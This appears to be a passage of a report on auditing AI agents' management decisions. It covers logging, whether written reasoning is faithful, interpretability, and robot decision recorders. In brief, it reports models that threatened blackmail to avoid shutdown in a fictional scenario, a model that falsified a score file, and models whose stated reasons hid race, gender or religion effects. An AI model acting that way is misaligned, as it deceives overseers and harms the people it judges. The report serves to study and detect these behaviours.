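| Which model did the software request, and which one answered? | Usually both names | Usually both names |
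| Which tools did the agent use, and did any fail? | Yes | Yes |
| What were the agent's standing instructions? | No | Yes |
| What did the invoice and the sales figures say? | No | Yes, if a tool returned them |
| Which of them led to the 5% rise? | No | No |

Recording retrieved documents may still not capture their text, because the format requires little more than an identifier and a relevance score for each. The conventions are also still in development. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, says that even the most mature add-on that follows the conventions records content only if users switch this on. TrueFoundry, another vendor, says support still varies between programming languages.

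Recording more would not change the last row of the table, because even the full content of every tool result does not show which result changed the price. To find out, a tester has to change a result and rerun the agent, as in the cheaper-invoice test, and cannot do this if the log contains only tool names.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports on logs from a test of AI agents on financial tasks. The logs kept the tools' names but did not consistently keep the requests and results, so nobody could judge whether the evidence supported the decisions. If the software could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it entered the last option on the list, which was "investigate" for compliance cases. The logs did not distinguish these automatic entries from the model's own decisions, so a reader might look for the reasons behind a decision that the model never made.

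### What deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on products in use. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provide a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning. Six show summarised reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached their limit.

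Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agents, and these are the most likely to do management work. For many of them, public documents do not make clear whether a customer can follow individual runs. The entries are based on public information and correspondence with the developers, not on tests of the agents, so the figures describe what companies disclose, and a platform may keep much better logs than it advertises. Only four of the developers sent substantive comments on the draft entries. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about how developers manage their risks. It chose its agents differently, so the two editions do not show a trend.

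Evidence on what companies store internally is weaker. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), a marketing article by a consultancy, says that there is often no record of an agent's actions. It cites a survey in which most organisations could not verify what their agents do, but does not name the survey or give the number of respondents.

### The case against recording everything

OpenTelemetry's reasons for leaving content out by default are the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to technical data and personal data.

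For management decisions, storage is the weakest of these reasons. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, 100 rounds produce 200,000 new tokens, which take up less than a megabyte if the software saves each piece once. Storage looks expensive because the software sends the model the whole conversation again in every round, which adds up to about 10 million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes of text. The cost is negligible for a dismissal or a change in opening hours, but it matters for a service that handles millions of conversations a day or an agent that watches security cameras.

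Privacy is a stronger objection, because a complete log of an AI shop manager's work would include employees' messages about illness, their pay and their reasons for being late. The company may have needed a message for only one decision about a shift, and keeping it for years could harm the employee and break data-protection law. Staff who know that an agent keeps every message may also stop giving it information it needs for its decisions.

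Full logs also create a risk for the company. They bring together supplier prices, plans for closures and sometimes passwords that the agent used with its tools, so a thief who gets the log gets all of these at once. Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand whatever the company has kept. These risks give the company a reason to keep less, though probably not one that a dismissed employee should accept.

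For large or sensitive systems, OpenTelemetry suggests a split like the one Ojewale and colleagues recommend, with the content stored under separate access controls. An engineer can then see that a tool failed without reading an employee's sick note. A company could also keep records for different periods, deleting the content behind routine stock orders after a month but keeping the file on a dismissal until the time for a legal claim has passed. But nobody knows in advance which routine entries will matter. A cashier's till receipts look like ordinary stock data until an agent uses them to recommend her dismissal, and by then the company may have deleted the oldest ones.

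## Is the reasoning an agent writes down the reasoning behind its decision?

Suppose a company saves everything its pricing agent reads and writes, including the full reasoning that some providers withhold. In its reasoning about the coffee price, the agent writes that the supplier now charges more, that the margin has fallen below 30%, and that a 5% price rise would restore it. An auditor finds each statement true, but the agent may still have raised the price for another reason.

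A language model calculates each token of its reasoning from all the text in its context window, including details such as an applicant's first name or a hint about what the owner wants. It then calculates its answer from the same text plus the reasoning it has written. A detail can therefore change the decision directly, or by making the reasoning slightly more favourable, even if the reasoning never mentions that detail.

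Researchers often treat written reasoning, also called "chain of thought" (CoT), as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model.

### A score for faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that in fact changed the decision. A tester can measure this by running the cheaper-invoice test on many cases, changing the same factor in each:

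faithfulness score = changed decisions in which the reasoning names the factor ÷ all changed decisions

Suppose an agent handles 200 requests from branches for extra staff. The tester submits each request twice, once with a line saying the branch manager plays golf and once without it. The decision changes in 40 cases, and the agent cites golf as a factor in its written reasoning in 10 of them, so the score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 160 cases don't count because the decision stayed the same.

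Some of the 40 changes may be due to chance. The tester can estimate how many by repeating the requests without changing anything. If 12 of 200 decisions change anyway, golf probably accounts for only about 28 of the 40 changes. If all 10 mentions of golf are among those 28, the score rises to about 36%. Without this control, the tester would count golf as wrongly omitted from the written reasoning even in cases where it had no effect on the decision.

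Written reasoning can also include a factor that made no difference. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes the reverse test: change a condition described as pivotal in the system's reasoning, and the outcome should change. If the stated reason for rejecting a patient from a medical trial is that it accepts only stage IV cancer, changing her cancer to stage IV should change the decision. If the outcome stays the same, that may only mean that a second reason was also sufficient, as in the coffee example.

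A high score does not make a decision good, since an agent that refused staff to every golfer and openly gave that as the reason would score 100%. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose only stated reason for going ahead with a deal was a shortage that the other side had invented. In other cases, agents read the evidence correctly but drew a conclusion it did not support. Percentages from different papers often measure different things. *Loyal Agents* uses "faithfulness" for how well the evidence supports each line of reasoning, while *RFEval* (2026) tests whether the text is consistent and whether altering it changes the output.

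### Hints in exam questions

The early experiments used multiple-choice questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared models' answers to similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The feature changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this design but disputes the conclusions others have drawn from it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and tested models trained to reason at length. The rate at which the models revealed the hints they had used was often below 20%.

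Newer faithfulness scores range from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 freely available models tested in *Lie to Me* (2026), according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a study in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that makes better decisions also explains them more faithfully.

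### One résumé, two names

The best evidence from a management task comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the name, email address and pronouns, so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or White, and female or male. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination.

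In a bare setting, the warnings worked and the groups had nearly equal interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. They remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed every passage about diversity from Meta's description.

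Making a model write its reasoning first did not reliably prevent bias. Three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and asked for only a yes or no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons, but came back when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% instruction. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, also found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it in some models.

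Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with another model, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning mentioned neither in any of these cases, so its faithfulness score was 0%. With 63 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Chance may explain some of the 63 changes, but it would not favour the same groups so consistently.

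One pair of answers shows how reasonable the text can look. The résumé described an IT specialist with about 20 years' experience, an engineering degree and a military background. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model noted that the experience was in government, judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but rejected him for his government background and lack of experience at a modern technology company. It criticized the résumé's format in both answers. An auditor who had only Baker's file would probably accept the rejection, since each criticism has some basis in the résumé. The auditor would need both answers to see that the model had treated the same government experience differently.

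*Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined this pattern on a much larger scale. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of résumés, in groups that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary contained three factual sentences and one evaluation, so the two could be compared. The paper reports that names can change how the evaluation is framed and so make hiring decisions unstable. A fact-check of Baker's file would not catch this, because the facts could all be correct.

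Models also give similar reasoning for opposite decisions outside hiring. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and gave them documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Their written reasoning was almost as similar between opposite answers as between matching ones. Most of the text stated what the model had learned about the subject, and only a small part varied with the choice. A manager's agent faces the same conflict when an invoice contradicts a price in its memory.

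Karvonen and Marks's tests omitted detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders. The direction of the bias may also differ between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found one that favoured White-sounding names and male names. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses. Human recruiters are not a neutral baseline either. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2004 field experiment in which White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than Black-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés.

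### Factors nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a small sample of applications and suggest possible factors. Their software then wrote versions of each application with and without a factor and compared the decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported a factor if it significantly changed decisions but the models mentioned it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

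They again found race and gender among the factors, partly because their hiring test used Karvonen and Marks's résumés, so the two results are not fully independent. They also found factors few people would have thought of, such as the ability to speak Spanish in hiring and a formal tone in loan applications. The hiring effects were smaller this time, at about 3 to 5 percentage points.

A loan test with Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest to the staffing example. The software added one sentence about the applicant's religion without changing the finances. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses named religion as a factor. In one pair, the model called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one response, but decided in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness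 outweighed the same debt.

The method discards every factor that the reasoning names more than 30% of the time, so these results do not measure the models' average faithfulness. The models discussed many ordinary factors that influenced them, such as how close an applicant lived to the job, but their reasoning was least informative about some of the factors that a rejected applicant would most want to know about.

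A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok dismissed such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues' definition counts a dismissal as a mention. If the detail nevertheless changed the decision, the model would get credit for a false denial. An auditor should therefore count a mention only if the text presents the factor as a reason for the decision.

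The method performed fairly well in a trial in which Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. Their software detected 85% of the secret biases and never reported an open one as hidden. The software used another language model to check whether a text named a factor, and that model agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 samples, so a figure such as 12.4% is approximate. The software can find only factors that a person or machine has suggested.

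Arcuschin and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that training a model for correct answers makes its reasoning less faithful. They compared a model trained this way with an ordinary counterpart on loan decisions. The two cited almost the same share of the suggested factors, 97.0% and 97.2%, and had the same number of hidden biases. The effect of this training probably depends on the task.

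There is less evidence about other management work. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated pricing agent that was told to increase revenue and protect the brand, and that failed in opposite ways when only the framing of those instructions changed. The paper promotes a rival design and does not measure whether the agent mentioned the framing in its reasoning, but an auditor could test this in the same way as a name on a résumé.

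### How an unnamed factor works through the text

Even unfaithful reasoning can help cause the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran some of Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and collected 500 pieces of written reasoning for each résumé and name. They estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the difference between the model's decisions about Black women and White men came from the model writing different sentences about them.

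So the name changed which sentences the model wrote, and those sentences changed the decision. For example, a remark that the candidate was overqualified made the model more likely to answer "no". If Baker's case worked the same way, the criticisms in his file contributed to his rejection, but his name had increased the chance that the model would write them. The 77.5% figure is rough because Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés on which the model often changed its answer, and the effect was statistically significant for only five.

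Macar and colleagues found a similar process in exam questions. A model received a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and wrote reasoning that led to B without mentioning the professor. They then moved this reasoning, a few sentences at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose B. They call this "nudged reasoning". An auditor may find no lie in it, because the bias comes from many small choices about which facts to recall and which doubts to pursue.

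The same method can also show that a stated reason had little effect on a decision. In a fictional office scenario, several models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, and some wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues removed those sentences, let the models continue from that point many times and discarded any continuation that repeated the idea. The models still made threats about as often. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The most alarming sentence in an agent's reasoning may therefore explain little about why it acted.

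The result also depends on how a tester alters the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves, the models often ignored or soon overrode them, and the decisions changed little. Replacement sentences that the model might have written at that point had much larger effects. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes auditing agents by altering steps in their reasoning. If a replacement step did not fit the rest of the text, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the original step was unimportant.

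### When the model has to write the steps down

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded to the early experiments. It argues that developers can monitor a model without an account of every influence on it, and that its written reasoning may contain enough information in practice. METR compares this reasoning to a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning.

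A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it for the next step, much as a person does with long division. Much of the calculation is then in the text, and it would be hard for the model to get the answer right without writing it out. METR tested this by modifying Anthropic's hint tests. PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, a machine-written summary, reports that models were almost always faithful when they needed written steps to use the hint. METR also built a detector that could often identify from the text that a model had used a hint, even when the text did not state this.

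*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because the model performs many calculations at once and no short account could include them all. This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive, but a person whose loan depended on her religion still needs to know about that factor, whatever the reason for the omission. European data-protection law also entitles her to the principles "actually applied", which an incomplete account may not contain even if it is not deceptive.

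METR's argument also has a limit that matters for managers, because written reasoning can be necessary for a task without containing everything the model used, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent draws up a weekly rota for 30 people. It probably has to write down who is available, where shifts clash and how many hours each person has. But several rotas may satisfy all the rules, and the agent could pick the one that gives Maria every Sunday without writing down why.

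The table applies this to common management decisions. It is a judgement based on how many dependent steps each decision needs, since nobody has tested these decisions side by side.

| Decision | What the model probably has to work out in writing | What could decide the case without a mention |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rota | Availability, clashes and hours | Which of several valid rotas to choose |
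| Opening on Mondays | Corrected sales, margin and wages | Whether a doubtful receipt is a duplicate |
| Raising a price | Costs and margin at each price | How much weight to give to lost customers |
| Shortlisting an applicant | Very little | Name, college or style of writing |
| Recommending a dismissal | The number of breaches and what the policy says | Whether the breaches deserve a warning or dismissal |
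| Choosing a strategy | Forecasts, costs and dependencies | Which forecast to believe and how much risk to accept |

Written reasoning deserves the most trust for scheduling and calculation. If the agent calculates with a spreadsheet or program, the event log contains the formula and the result, which are better evidence than the agent's description of them. Written reasoning deserves the least trust for judgements about people, because a model can make these quickly and find plausible reasons for either answer. Luna's reasons for the dismissal at Andon Market, such as lateness and ignored instructions, would also have supported the final warning it offered as an alternative. Strategy combines calculation and judgement, so an auditor may follow the forecasts step by step and still not learn why the agent preferred the optimistic one.

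These boundaries may move as models improve, because a model that can do more steps internally can write fewer of them down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it was less useful to others for detecting what the model was doing.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the calculation itself. A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. If changing one pattern and leaving the rest alone changes the answer, that pattern helped cause the original answer.

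Karvonen and Marks did this with race and gender in four freely available models. They fed each model a separate set of short, artificial cases and compared its average internal numbers for Black and White people, and for women and men. The difference between two averages gave them a direction along which the model represented race or gender. While the model read the real résumés, they moved its internal numbers for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. If one group averaged 6 and the other averaged 2, they would set every applicant to 4, and the model could no longer tell the groups apart along that direction.

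The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. This is strong evidence that the models had used race and gender, although their reasoning named neither. The method also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college. A college can suggest prestige or location as well as race, so this result helped to show that race mattered. The method had side effects. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, and its overall interview rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Some of that rise may come from correcting bias, but an auditor would want to know what else had changed.

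In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues presented a method that does not require researchers to choose a concept first. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, averaged over 1,000 varied texts. When applied to a running model, the method lists words that the model is ready to use but may never write. For example, when Claude read code with an unmarked mistake, the list included "ERROR".

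A word on the list could accompany the calculation without affecting it, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

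In an example closer to management, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead of improving the system. While it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared among the internal words. This would be a useful warning to an owner who saw only the better score. But the word alone does not show that the internal pattern it describes caused the edit. To test that, the researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the model still falsified the file.

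The patterns the method can read make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps, but still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before. A quick yes or no on a résumé may resemble those simpler tasks, in which case a bias could operate largely outside the readable part. The absence of "female" from the list would therefore not show that the model was unbiased. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might find "late" but not "attendance policy".

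Most employers could not use either method on their own agent, because both require access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services ordinarily do not have. Anthropic was studying its own model, though it has released code for others, and a researcher at Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a freely available model. Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Gurnee and colleagues traced a decision that a company had made about a real employee.

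An employer without such access can still change the name on a résumé and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* calls this comparison the gold standard for showing discrimination, but an expensive one, because it takes dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and new tests whenever the developer retrains the model.

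## Does a humanoid body make a decision easier or harder to trace?

An employer can run the résumé test only if it knows which system made the decision. This may be unclear with a humanoid robot, because the robot that announces a decision may have had no part in making it. A robot's cameras and motors give investigators data that an office program does not, but most of this data concerns how the robot moved, and few management decisions depend on that.

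### Who is speaking?

Suppose a humanoid robot tells the coffee shop's staff that the shop will close on Mondays. The staff may be unable to tell whether a person wrote that sentence in advance or a chatbot produced it, because the robot's face and voice are the same in both cases. Skubis and Wodarski describe three speech systems for the robot Sophia. With a timeline editor, a person writes the speech in advance, and the robot speaks it while small motors move its face. A chatbot interprets a listener's question, searches a database and produces a short answer. The third system, OpenCog, was still in development and was meant to grow into a more general form of AI. They do not say which system produces the answers of Mika, another robot from the same maker.

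A person can also speak through the figure. French television footage shows people putting on the equipment to play Tang Yu, though it does not show that someone always operates it. Software could process the leave requests while a person in the equipment gives the speeches, and a record of one activity would contain little information about the other.

For the announcement about Mondays, the record would need different things in each case:

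| Source of the words | Who or what may have decided | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The author, or the person the author wrote it for | The text, its author and whoever approved it |
| Chatbot | Possibly nobody, if the model made up the decision | The question, the full reply, the model version and its instructions |
| Human operator | The operator or a superior | The operator's name, and when they took and gave up control |
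| Separate decision system | That system and whoever approved its proposal | A case number that leads to the system's own record |

A transcript would be identical in all four cases. The software that controls the robot therefore has to label the source of each statement when the robot makes it. Asking the robot later is unreliable because a chatbot may say it made a decision that the owner made.

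The source of the robot's words can also change during a conversation. The robot might read out the owner's script, then switch to the chatbot when an employee asks why the shop cannot open in the mornings. The decision record contains the true reason, that morning sales would not cover the wages. A chatbot without access to that record might answer that few customers come before noon, and the employee would reasonably take this as the owner's reason.

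### What a physical robot adds to the record

A robot can also collect the data for a decision. Suppose it walks along the shop's shelves and counts 12 bags of coffee, and an AI agent orders more because of the count. To check the order, an auditor needs the camera images, what the software recognised in them, the robot's planned route, the commands to its motors and any input from a remote operator.

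*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends logs that also identify the software and hardware versions, the task, the authorisations, any human interventions and the outcome. It lists proposed and executed actions separately, which matters if a safety limit stops the robot halfway along the shelf. The plan would then cover all the stock, but the agent would have a count of only half.

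All these entries need a common clock. If the camera's clock is three seconds behind the clock that records the robot's position, and the robot walks at one metre a second, an auditor will match every picture to a place three metres from where it was taken. The "coffee" in the picture might then appear to be on the tea shelf. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) warns that sensor data without timing, calibration and context "may preserve bytes while losing physical meaning".

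Remote operators make the record harder to interpret. If the robot misses a bag behind a box and an operator steers its arm to move the box, the count is partly the operator's work. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes control software that keeps the operator's input linked to the robot's action and the physical result. The software also blocks recording until the robot and its sensors meet set conditions, so a broken camera should be discovered before the count rather than during an investigation.

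Corrections need the same care as the duplicate receipts in the Monday case. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged inspection robot whose software links each image to a place on a map, a mission and an inspection policy. If a person later corrects what the model recognised, the record keeps both versions. With a similar record in the shop, an auditor could see that the robot counted 12 bags, that an employee changed the count to nine, and which figure the agent used for the order.

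### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

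The recorder stores three kinds of record. The first describes the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it. The second gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest. The third contains data from the robot's operation, such as sensor readings, the motors' target and actual positions, camera images, and text commands and replies. Each record of this third kind includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the clocks differ. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

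In the draft's sample log, an operator's "Run" command has the same timestamp as an earlier "Halt" command, although it appears between entries made about 12 seconds later. This is probably a copying mistake, but an investigator who sorted such a log by time would think the operator had told the robot to halt and run at the same moment.

The draft also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". This field is optional, as are the sensor and motor fields, so a recorder could meet the draft standard without storing any decisions. If a language model supplies the reason, the recorder will store the text, but that explanation may not describe how the decision was made.

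The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, which is a problem for management decisions. The draft suggests recording movement and nearby obstacles every two seconds and a camera image every ten. At that rate, a recorder with room for 10,000 entries would start overwriting after about four and a half hours. That may be long enough to investigate a collision, which people usually notice at once, but an employee may not challenge a decision for weeks. The company would have to copy the relevant entries into the decision's record before the recorder overwrote them.

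### The levels in IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 7001-2021, for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. The draft, which Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *IEEE P7001*, distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system can reach a different level for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The published standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

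For robots, the draft's levels for users and accident investigators are roughly these:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A device that records the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
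| 4 | Answers to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a suitable manual could qualify. Winfield, Booth and colleagues therefore say it is misleading to claim only that a system complies, and they want the level stated for each group. In their example of an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, level 3 is enough for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

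A robot that recommended dismissals would need at least level 4, because the lower levels do not include reasons. No level requires a list of rejected options or the name of the person who approved the recommendation. The five groups also fit accidents better than employment. A dismissed employee is hardly a user of the robot that assessed her, so she might get its reasons only through a lawyer.

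When the draft appeared, robots that could answer "why" questions were beyond the state of the art. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) describes one that worked in a public space. It measured how far away people were and where they were looking, then decided whether to approach them. To explain a decision, its software changed these values in a model of the robot's decision process until the decision changed. The robot could then say what it had done, why, and what it would have done in a different situation.

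An answer produced this way is much better evidence than a chatbot's, because it comes from the structure that made the decision. It can still be wrong about the world, for example if the robot misjudged where somebody was looking. Love and colleagues list such uncertainty as an unsolved problem. The method also requires a decision process that engineers can write down as a set of causes and effects, which many newer robots do not have.

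### Robots that write a plan before they move

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the coffee on the shelf" into a series of movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) explains that the traditional version learns to do this directly from recorded demonstrations. It produces no text between the image and the movement, so if the robot puts the coffee on the wrong shelf, an auditor has nothing to read that shows whether the robot misunderstood the instruction, misidentified the shelf or missed.

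Newer models write a plan before they act. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines two models and can control several robots, including the humanoid Apollo. One model breaks a task into steps, using tools such as web search, and checks whether each step has succeeded. The other turns the steps into movement and can write down what it is about to do. If the robot is asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model might look up the weather and give the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The movement model then writes shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket and closing the gripper.

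Google DeepMind reports that having its robots write out their steps improved their progress on long tasks and made their behaviour easier to interpret. The written steps give an auditor several places to look for a mistake. DeepMind measured the progress, but it supports the claim about interpretability only with examples and its own judgement.

A readable plan may not control the movement. *Do What You Say* found that most failures occurred because the robot did not carry out the plan it had written. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) tests a different kind of plan, a series of points through which the robot should pass. The tester moves a point and compares the change in the robot's movement with the variation that occurs anyway when the model runs again. If moving the point by 10 cm shifts the hand by 1 cm, but the hand varies by 1 cm without any change, the point may have had no effect.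 A further test is to erase the plan:

usefulness of the plan = success rate with the plan − success rate without it

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* interprets both results together with the robot's normal success rate and its response to changes in the images, and treats neither result alone as proof.

In at least one model, the written reasoning does affect the robot's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a simulated robot a corrupted instruction but replaced its written reasoning with the text it would have produced from the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. A person could correct that robot by editing its reasoning, but anyone able to insert false text could also misdirect it. Its log should therefore record who changed the text.

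Better performance does not guarantee faithful reasoning in robots either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models, which also turn images into movement. They compared 200 responses from a model before and after further training. Its planned paths often improved even when its reasoning stayed the same or matched the scene less well. They suggest a test like the one with the cheaper invoice. If the stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, researchers can remove the tree from the picture and check whether the car stays in its lane.

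Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent with each other, and it responded to such altered scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. They still consider consistency necessary but not sufficient, because a model could choose its action in some other way and then write reasons to match. Readable plans may also be temporary, because researchers are developing robots that reason in internal numbers instead of text, as in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026).

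For most management decisions, the robot's movement matters little. A robot that announces the Monday closure uses its motors only to gesture, so an auditor can ignore them. Movement matters if it affected the data, as in the stock count, or if the robot carried out the decision itself.

### When a robot assigns the work

Robots have made at least one kind of real management decision, assigning tasks. Gombolay and colleagues studied this in 2015 with teams of people and autonomous mobile robots in manufacturing. According to Skubis and Wodarski's summary, the robots could allocate tasks better than people, and people were willing to give up control to them. Workers still valued human teammates more, but giving a robot authority over the team raised its perceived value more than giving a human teammate the same authority did. People also tended to take on more of the work themselves when their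 teammate was a robot.

Task allocation is fairly easy to trace if the robot follows a stated goal, such as finishing as early as possible. An auditor who knows the tasks, how long each takes and the workers' skills can calculate whether another allocation would have been faster. This would not show whether the allocation was fair, because two plans might finish at the same time even though one gives all the heavy lifting to one person.

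The summary covers performance and attitudes, but not whether workers could find out why they got a task. It also doesn't describe the robots as humanoid, so the study provides no evidence that a human-like body makes decisions easier to trace. The same software could have displayed its allocation on a screen.

### Does a body make people agree?

*Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) compared the same kind of explanation from a talking computer and from iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Participants had 30 minutes to learn how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Twenty-two worked with the computer, 22 with the robot and 11 alone. Those with an assistant could ask what it would do next and why. Afterwards, everyone ran the plant for ten minutes and took a test.

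Both assistants used the same decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the plant. Their explanations came directly from the tree. For example, an assistant could explain that the plant needed water because the level had fallen to 25 or below. Half of each assisted group heard the most important reason that the assistant had not yet given. The other half heard adaptive explanations, which focused on why the assistant's choice differed from the participant's likely choice.

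With adaptive explanations, participants who had asked "why" switched from their own choice to the robot's in 65.37% of moves on average, compared with 47.08% for the computer (p = 0.038). They did not learn more from the robot than from the computer. People who had worked alone caused more faults during training but scored significantly higher on the test than three of the four assisted groups. Matarese and colleagues suggest that people working alone explored more because no expert was influencing them.

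The difference between the robot and the computer is weak evidence because each figure comes from only about 11 people. The experiment compared three types of move for two types of question and two types of explanation, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. The computer group took part in Germany and the others in Italy. The robot made eye contact and smiled, so its manner may have mattered more than its body. The result still shows why obedience is a poor measure of an explanation, since both assistants drew their reasons from the same tree. Matarese and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that explanations based on common ground between a person and a robot can influence people more than accurate ones.

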